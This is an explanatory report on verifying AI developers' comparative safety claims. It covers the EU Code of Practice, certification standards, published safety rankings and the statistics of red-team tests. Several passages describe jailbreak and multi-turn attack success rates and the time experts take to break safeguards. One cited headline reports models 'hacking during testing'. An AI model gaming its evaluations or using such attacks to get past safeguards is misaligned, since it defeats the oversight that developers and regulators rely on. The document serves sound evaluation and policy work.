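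| Detail | OpenAI's "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety" | The Code's "similarly safe or safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "Safety" | One systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons |
| Compared with | The industry | One reference model |
| Date | 21 May 2024, with no expiry | The date of the report; if the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on the full duties |
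| Measure | None | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences |
| Evidence | A list of ten practices | A written justification to the AI Office |

An assessor can dispute any entry in the right-hand column, for instance by rerunning a benchmark. But the test wouldn't help a company prove that its safeguards are industry-leading. The benchmark condition concerns capability, so a model much more capable than the reference fails it even if its filter is far better. Companies tend to make their boldest safety claims about such models.

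The visibility condition is the part most worth copying. It lets a developer use a model other than its own as a reference only if it knows that model in depth, which rules out most competitors' models. By the same standard, a developer that can't see a competitor's safeguards shouldn't claim its own are better.

One weakness is that models that predate the Code can serve as references without having gone through its risk assessment. Samwald and his fellow chairs named Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code came out, so it would count as predating the Code, although its model card had been missing that April. Another weakness is that the developer is the first to judge what is "material" and what it could have foreseen.

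Small increases can also add up. Suppose each of five successive models scores 2% higher than the one before, and the developer treats every step as minor. The fifth scores about 10% higher than the original reference (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10). The chapter sets no explicit limit on such chains, so an assessor should ask for a comparison with the original reference as well as the latest one.

The web copy of the chapter in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* has a slightly different benchmark condition from the official document. It requires the tests to cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk, while the official document refers only to "relevant" benchmarks. The web version is stricter and probably better, but a checker should quote the official one.

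Developers must normally publish a summary of their report on a model if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but not if the model is similarly safe or safer. This is the Code's only comparative claim with written criteria, and the public may never see the argument for it, which can stay private to the developer and the AI Office.

### When outsiders have to test the model

Developers who follow the Code must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is a "similarly safe or safer model", or if they can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer may still release the model but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

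Evaluators count as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. They also need expertise in the risk, adequate security, and an agreement to protect confidential information if they receive any. They get adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks.

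The developer has to attach any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain which exception applies. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, covered external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

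The rule for security is weaker, since the chapter lists regular independent security reviews as a way to validate protections "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company confident in its own security team could read this as permission to skip these reviews. A developer could therefore follow the Code and claim to have the best-protected weights without any outside check of that claim.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

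Customers are more likely to come across ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified. CEPA describes the standard as AI's first global trust mark, but notes that certification doesn't guarantee that Claude is safe from misuse or that ChatGPT's answers are accurate.

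An outside auditor examines how the company manages AI risks before awarding the certificate. Anthropic lists the main elements of its certification as policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring, information for users, and clear roles and oversight. The standard resembles ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. Both use a plan-do-check-act cycle, according to Oracle, which also holds the certificate. A company applying this cycle to a weapons filter would set its aims and a testing schedule, run the filter, review the results and correct what went wrong.

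The auditor checks that the company has this cycle and follows it. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls. In principle, two companies could both pass even if one company's filter missed 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and the other's missed 1 in 20, as long as both measured their failures and worked on them.

One good reason to certify process is that the same standard has to suit a chatbot developer, a bank and a hospital, and no single failure rate would make sense for all of them. Another is that a company without a routine for finding failures is unlikely to know how good its safeguards are. The certificate is useful evidence that a company isn't negligent, but not of how it compares with other certified companies.

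A certificate's scope matters too. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. A regulator should check that a certificate covers the specific product in the company's claim.

Anthropic called itself "one of the first frontier AI labs" to gain the certificate. Anyone can check this claim by looking up the certification dates, but the dates don't show how well Anthropic's safeguards work.

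### Standards still on the way

Europe is writing more specific standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, have a joint committee called JTC 21 that drafts them at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether each finished standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. Companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

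The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls its publication "a significant milestone". It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The JTC 21 committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Three of the drafts appear below, with dates from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

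| Document | Drafted by | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | JTC 21 | Quality management for AI providers | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | JTC 21 | AI risk management | Out for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | JTC 21 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Out for comment from May 2026; publication expected 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | JTC 21 | Logging, or keeping records of what an AI system does | Out for comment from May 2026; publication expected 30 May 2027 |
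| NIST AI 200-2 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A method for designing AI evaluations | First public draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 |
| Testing standard | NIST, then a private standards body | Testing and evaluation of AI | Outline issued in 2025; full draft planned |

None of the European standards in the table was written for the claims in this report's opening section. The Commission asked for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers hire or help run critical infrastructure. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only with the Act's quality-management article for such systems. A frontier developer could follow EN 18286 without showing whether its weapons filter works. EN 18286 is also a management-system standard, so it has the same limits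 as ISO/IEC 42001.

Work on the standards is late. According to its iTeh listing, the logging draft was due to go out for comment in February 2025 but went out 15 months later. In July, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delayed standards as one reason.

To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if national members respond positively during the comment stage (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments then have to wait for the next version. Companies get a standard sooner, but may have to work with flaws that reviewers have already pointed out. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.

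The Commission has proposed a wider reform that would cut the average time to develop a European standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). The reform would also let companies use some intermediate results to show compliance before a standard is finished. Parliament and the member states still have to agree. Even four years is a long time for frontier AI, given how often Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy this year.

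The newest draft from NIST, which houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is about evaluation and describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". Tailored tests may well suit each product better, but if two developers design their own, their scores can't show which of them is ahead.

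BABL AI's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Outline for AI Testing and Evaluation* reports that NIST is also preparing a separate testing standard, which it plans to pass to a private standards body. The resulting standard would be voluntary.

Two non-profits are trying to shape this work. The industry-supported Frontier Model Forum sent NIST comments on the outline in September 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that wants independent audits of every frontier developer. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) covered its launch in January. AVERI's definition of an audit, given in Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, includes judging a developer's practices "against relevant standards", so an auditor needs suitable standards to do that part of the job, whatever level of assurance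 it aims for.

### Developers help to write their own standard

In a field this young, many of the people who know what good practice looks like work for the companies under review. The Code reflects this by counting a practice as best practice when the providers of the most advanced models accept it. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming there would be only about 5 to 15 such providers. If these providers all settled for a weak test of their filters, the standard would fall and each could still say that it followed best practice.

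The Code has two protections against this. First, the state of the art includes research, so a university laboratory can raise the standard by publishing a better method before any company has adopted it. Second, developers may go ahead only if a model's systemic risks are acceptable, whatever their competitors do. This second protection is limited because each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, though it has to justify them.

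Developers also influence formal standards. The Frontier Model Forum says it drew on its member firms' technical expertise for its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). This is proper, since NIST had invited comments and a standard written without the people who run these tests would probably be worse. The risk is that the companies' existing methods become the definition of adequate testing, partly because few others have the experience to propose alternatives.

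In Europe, a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, followed similar concerns about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. In November, the Ombudswoman called for more openness about how EU standards for AI are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Miles Brundage, who co-founded AVERI, reached a similar view at OpenAI, where he led policy research. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes him as having learned there that "companies are figuring out the norms" themselves. He wants outsiders to check their work, but these auditors would still depend on the companies' norms until someone else wrote better ones.

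One alternative is to borrow standards from older industries. The Commission's report on Commitment 8 uses best practice from other safety-critical industries to interpret the rules on responsibility. This works fairly well for governance, because the reasons for separating the person who takes a risk from the person who checks it are much the same at an AI developer as at a bank or a chemical plant. It helps less in deciding how many jailbreaks a weapons filter should withstand.

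### Fixed lists and outcomes

Detailed requirements would leave developers less room to set their own standard, but a fixed list soon becomes outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code's chairs wrote that this threshold may have been appropriate when it covered only a handful of models, but that estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years. They recommended reviewing the Code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

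Regulators can instead judge outcomes. For security, the Code lets a developer replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, if the developer justifies the change to the AI Office. It also states that developers who achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means should get credit for advancing the state of the art. An outcome-based requirement can stay current without a new edition, and it doesn't penalise a company for inventing something better.

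Assessing an alternative to a safeguard on the Code's list takes much more work than checking the listed safeguard. For example, the Code lists an alert when someone copies model weights to an unmanaged device, which an assessor can check in an afternoon by trying to copy a harmless file. If a developer drops the alert and argues that its hardware makes copying impossible, the assessor has to judge whether the Code's ten skilled attackers could get around the hardware. That could take weeks of testing and experts who are hard to hire. The developer will also know its own system better than the assessor does, and may have chosen the alternative because it is cheaper.

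The Code's chairs doubted that the AI Office had enough people for work like this. In July 2025 they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and proposed a technical foresight unit. Without one, the AI Office would struggle to determine the state of the art and might have to rely on a developer's account of it.

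The security rule is probably the best compromise available. The list applies by default, so an assessor with little time still has something definite to check, and a developer must justify any departure from it. To check an industry-leading claim, though, the assessor would need several companies to measure the same outcome in the same way, which the Code doesn't require.

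## Comparing developers from what they publish

Without common measurements, people who rank AI developers on safety mostly compare the documents those developers publish. This practice is recent. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* appeared in September 2024, only four companies had published safety frameworks, and only one earlier source had proposed criteria for judging them.

### How to score a document

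One of the most detailed comparisons is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the framework states how much risk the company will accept for each type of risk it covers. To score this, a checker searches the framework for a relevant passage, copies it out, compares it with a written checklist, and records a score with the reason for it.

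SaferAI's scale runs from 0% (the framework doesn't mention the subject) through 50% (a structured approach with important gaps) to 100% (exemplary). Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish similar records for their Foundation Model Transparency Index. One entry in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* covers web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training. It links to an Anthropic document that names the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, and describes how website owners can opt out. The next entry, on using customers' data in training, has a score of 0. Readers who disagree with either score can look up the passage.

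A second person should then score the same documents. At SaferAI, one researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two colleagues reviewed all the scores, and the team resolved most of its disagreements. Reviewing scores this way catches mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen a score may be swayed by it. If a company is likely to contest the comparison, it would be better to have two people score separately and to publish how often they agreed.

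The checker also has to record what is missing. A score of zero can mean that a company doesn't do something or that it hasn't written about it, and the document alone rarely shows which.

### The AI Safety Index

The widest of these comparisons is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute chose the companies mainly from a public leaderboard of model capability and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

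Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company ran on its main model and whether outsiders tested it before release. Current harms (9) covers benchmark results, safety incidents, privacy and military use. The safety frameworks domain (4) uses SaferAI's categories, and existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling much more capable AI. Governance (4) covers company structure and whistleblower protection. Information sharing (10) includes whether a company publishes its model's standing instructions and its stance on regulation.

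The evidence came from public documents, news reports and other groups' benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, plus a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the index began that xAI had not answered.

Seven outside reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against absolute standards, and each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

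| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
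| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top grade is A+, worth 4.3. Anthropic's 2.66 is 1.64 points below that and 0.04 below a B-.

Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed but criticised the company's military work, its lack of an independent audit and its retreat from the promise to pause. Anthropic was also the only company to publish both its model's standing instructions and a specification of how the model should behave. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's testing covered the broadest range of risks. But OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the company disclosed that outside testing had finished only after broad use inside the company.

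Reviewers credited Google DeepMind for its watermarks, which mark AI output so that others can detect it, and for linking its framework to recognised security levels. Its main weakness was that reviewers couldn't tell which body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta did well on threat modelling (working out how a model could lead to a catastrophe) but badly on child safety. Reviewers also objected that it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company.

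Of the other companies, only xAI has published a safety framework. Reviewers found no clear decision-maker in it, and cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok chatbot to make sexual abuse images of children. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, without one, got their framework grades largely because of China's regulatory environment. Alibaba's benchmark results were better than reviewers expected, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's were poor. Mistral was also the most dismissive of frontier risks.

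Small score changes between editions mean little. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It now has 2.28 and a C, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported, although one passage of the new edition still gives it a C+. If one of the seven reviewers marks a company a full letter lower in one of the six domains, its overall score falls by about 0.02 (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6), so a single reviewer could account for most of OpenAI's drop. The institute has also added a reviewer and two indicators since December. But xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much too large to explain this way.

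The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This probably makes reviewers more candid, but outsiders can't recalculate the results or see how much the panel disagreed.

### Standards from nuclear power and aviation

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Scores in the original study ranged from 8% for Cohere to 35% for Anthropic. A later revision put Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33%, G42 (a company in Abu Dhabi) at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The median was 18%.

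The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers call aspirational. A fairer test of what companies could do today is the "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so the companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's best practices, but they would still fall well short of the standard.

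None of the twelve companies gave a figure for the maximum risk it would impose on society or had a systematic process for finding new kinds of risk. Most had no clear, binding commitment to stop development if safeguards proved inadequate. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Anthropic's narrow lead comes from governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. It earned points for letting staff report breaches anonymously and for having an executive responsible for the policy. OpenAI did better on identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analysing them (28% to 21%). Without the governance scores, OpenAI would come first, averaging about 33% to Anthropic's 29%.

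SaferAI also publishes ratings of the companies. The July 2025 ratings, covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), also used 65 criteria and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Google DeepMind had ranked second in the first ratings, in October 2024. Those ratings counted everything a company had published, including research papers, whereas the later ones counted only frameworks. SaferAI made the change partly to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot. Google DeepMind's fall may therefore come partly from the new rules and partly from its weak commitments.

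The revised study still scores the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI's ratings update of July 2026 is a better starting point for comparing current policies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, many of which have little to do with severe risks. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) took the fall as a sign that the industry is becoming more secretive. It may be, but the averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had also made several indicators stricter and added companies.

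*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, were the most open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The paper suggests that these five have an incentive to avoid a low score but little reason to aim for a high one.

### Do the rankings agree?

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Its safety frameworks grade | SaferAI study, revised | Transparency index, December 2025 |
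|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st of 9 | B- | 1st of 12 (34%) | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2nd | C+ | 2nd (33%) | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | C | 5th (20%) | Middle group |
| Meta | 4th | C- | 4th (21%) | Middle group |
| G42 | Not graded | Not graded | 3rd (24%) | Not scored |
| Amazon | Not graded | Not graded | Joint 6th (18%) | Middle group |

Both safety rankings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers set the grades. The rankings also rely on many of the same company documents, so a misleading document could distort both.

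Anthropic's first place is much more secure in the AI Safety Index than in SaferAI's study. No company has a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain. OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, with 2.54 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index, But No AI Firm Earns Above a C+*. Since Anthropic also has a C+ there, it trails by at most about 0.24. If the other domains were weighted equally, OpenAI would come first overall only if risk assessment counted for roughly two-thirds of the total.

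Google DeepMind and Meta swap places mainly because the two rankings use different criteria. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta with more explicit commitments to model threats and monitor released models, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also covers research, testing and conduct, where Google DeepMind is well ahead. Its reviewers preferred Google DeepMind on frameworks alone too, but they saw later documents and chose their own weights. The gap between the two companies in SaferAI's study is one percentage point, which is too small to matter.

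The percentages depend heavily on the standard used. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, once compared companies' safety policies with a list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gave them 34% and 18%. Both ranked Anthropic higher, but a company could quote the Leverhulme scores as evidence that it was doing well, and a critic could use SaferAI's to argue that it was failing.

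### A good policy and a working safeguard

These rankings mostly measure what companies disclose and promise. For example, a developer might commit to stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain threshold for biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues would give it credit for having the threshold, even if the company had set it so high that a dangerous model could fall below it. They acknowledge this limitation and say that judging the quality of a safeguard would require internal documents and test data.

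Companies also break their promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cybersecurity tests. The final version, published the month after the model's release, omitted those thresholds.

The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring results because its current harms domain includes benchmark scores and real incidents. But the Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance a floor. The institute also doesn't grade the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warned business readers that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

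These rankings would give reasonable support to a claim by Anthropic that it has the best written safety policy among the large American developers. They would give little support to a claim that its filters fail least often, which would require laboratory tests. Neither overall ranking supports OpenAI's broader claim to lead on safety, though OpenAI could cite the breadth of its risk testing. These results are from 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether the claim was true when OpenAI made it in May 2024.

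### Writing for the scorer

Once a ranking matters to companies, they have a reason to write documents that score well. In the transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports and worked closely with the scorers scored considerably higher. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies did this, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, while the researchers had to write the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A small difference between OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore reflect how much each helped the scorers.

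The public can use new information even if a company published it to raise its score. Promises are more of a concern, because writing a commitment into a policy is much easier than carrying it out. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make commitments mainly for their reputation.

The law can discourage companies from making firm promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". A firm promise is therefore somewhat better evidence in a policy with legal force than in a voluntary one.

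### The scorers' interests and the companies' objections

Organizations that score developers have their own aims, which can influence what they measure. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, and its choice of indicators reflects that. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company could take safety seriously and still oppose such a ban. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of ten indicators in one domain, so they probably have little effect on the overall ranking, but a checker could leave them out.

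The institute says it selected reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, but some of them campaign on AI policy, including Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Elon Musk was an early donor to the institute, but his company xAI received an F, so his donation doesn't appear to have made the grading more lenient.

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It helped write G42's framework, then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. G42 scored 90% on several governance criteria, including outside audits. SaferAI disclosed its role, and its help may simply have produced a better policy. But the criteria came from an earlier paper by SaferAI researchers, so G42 had advice from people who knew unusually well what the scorers wanted. A cautious reader would disregard G42's rank or ask someone else to score its framework again.

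Stelling and colleagues accept that a company's score could be too low if it does more internally than it publishes, but they argue that the criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly. A company might also worry that detailed commitments could expose it to lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues regard that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. These are good reasons for wanting better documents, but they don't show that a company with a poor document has poor safeguards.

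Anthropic argues against pausing alone, but the index's reviewers want the company to restore its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do. The grade for Anthropic's framework therefore depends partly on a policy dispute that scoring can't settle, and a reader who accepts Anthropic's argument could reasonably grade the framework higher.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its approach, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. The complaint has some merit, because a company that publishes few policies gives reviewers little to credit. The institute has tried to allow for national differences by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and comparing the indicators with European and American rules. But Mistral also did badly on other groups' safety benchmarks, which don't depend on how a company writes its policies.

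## Testing whether one developer's safeguards work better than another's

Mistral's poor benchmark results came from testing its models rather than reading its policies. To find out whether one developer's weapons filter works better than another's, a regulator needs to test both in the same way. This is difficult because two tests can both produce a failure rate but measure different things.

### Setting up a fair test

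Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that they got a model to answer. People often compare AI models using rates that were measured differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this mistake to judging two medical treatments by comparing three-year survival on one with two-year survival on the other.

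The regulator should first choose one harm, such as help with making biological weapons, and give both models the same requests. It should also check that the requests it counts as harmful really are. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of company rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The test should include ordinary biology questions too, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

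Testers with the same skills should spend the same amount of time on each model. The simplest way is to have the same people test both. Half of them should start with one model and half with the other, since they will improve as they go.

The testers also need equal access, because a team that knows how a filter works has an advantage over one that has only the public website. Testers and developers should agree in writing which safeguards will be on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the companies involved hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run.

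Testers comparing safeguards should use the product that customers buy, with its usual settings. They often ask for a version with fewer filters, which helps show what a model can do but reveals little about how well the product protects the public. Even one setting can change the results. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reported on tests of 15 models from five developers by Cisco, which sells security products. Attackers who could adapt over a conversation succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in its default mode, and roughly half as often when its reasoning mode was on.

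Testers should also define success before they start, including how many tries they allow. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported 89% success for one attack method and 31% for another. The study judged the first method by the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, and the second by a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the extra tries alone could produce a gap this large.

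The results also depend on the judge, often another AI model, that decides which answers are harmful. The judge may make different mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers to half of all requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured failure rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second.

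Researchers should explain any attempts they leave out of the count. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 while the models operated a web browser. Before exclusions, 2 of 158 attacks had succeeded. Both successes came on a task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment, and the researchers excluded that task. The exclusion was probably right, but readers can judge it only because the study gives both counts.

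### What 300 attempts can show

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get a weapons answer past developer A's filter, and none succeeds. If the filter's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

The rule of three is a shortcut that gives the same answer. After *n* attempts with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For the 140 browser attacks on the two models combined, the bound is about 2%, but only if the attempts were independent. The popular chatbot in the earlier example receives 10 million harmful attempts a year, so a bound of 1% still allows up to 100,000 dangerous answers.

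Now suppose that developer B's filter fails three times in 300, while A's has no failures. B's observed failure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. This is weak evidence that A's filter is better. If the two filters were equally good, each failure would be equally likely to occur with either one, and the chance of all three occurring with the same filter would be 2 × (½)³, or 25%. Researchers usually want this figure, the *p*-value, to be below 5% before they call a difference significant. With no failures for A, B's filter would have to fail at least six times to meet that threshold, and six failures would give a *p*-value of about 3%.

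Nor does the result show that the filters are equally good, because 300 attempts are too few to detect a modest difference. Suppose the true rates are 0.5% and 1%, so that B's filter lets through twice as much. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, a tester needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

attempts on each filter. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection.

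Rare failures are even harder to test for. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, considers a test that finds no failures on 520 harmful prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark. This clean result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. By the rule of three, showing that a filter fails less than once in 100,000 attempts would take 300,000 attempts without a failure. Benchmarks still work well for common failures, and a developer can calculate in advance what a clean result would allow it to claim.

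### Attackers who learn

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. A tester's 300 attempts might be 30 rewordings of each of ten methods. If all the rewordings of a method succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has only ten observations. If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound on the safeguards' failure rate is then about 26% instead of 1%.

Attackers also change their approach after a refusal and reuse whatever works. Two filters can each fail on 1% of test attempts, one at random and the other every time against a single method that makes up 1% of the test. The second filter is much more dangerous once an attacker discovers that method.

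In Cisco's tests, the ranking of developers depended on the type of attack. According to Help Net Security, Cisco used about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Anthropic's Claude models did best against single prompts, which succeeded at rates in the low single digits, but conversational attacks on them succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%, so Anthropic and Amazon could each have advertised that they came first.

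A few skilled attacks can reveal more than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur imagines a team whose attack campaign would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the safeguard is strong rise by a factor of nine. Suppose instead that each fixed prompt would break the weak safeguard 0.1% of the time and the strong one 0.05% of the time. It would then take about 4,400 prompts, all unsuccessful, to provide the same evidence. But a team that breaks weak and strong safeguards equally often can't tell from a campaign's result which kind it tested, so a high attack success rate doesn't prove that a test is good.

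Testers also report how many hours an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. This time can differ between safeguards even when all of them eventually fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The Institute's experts got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a method that was already public. They needed a new method and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to get past the second system's.

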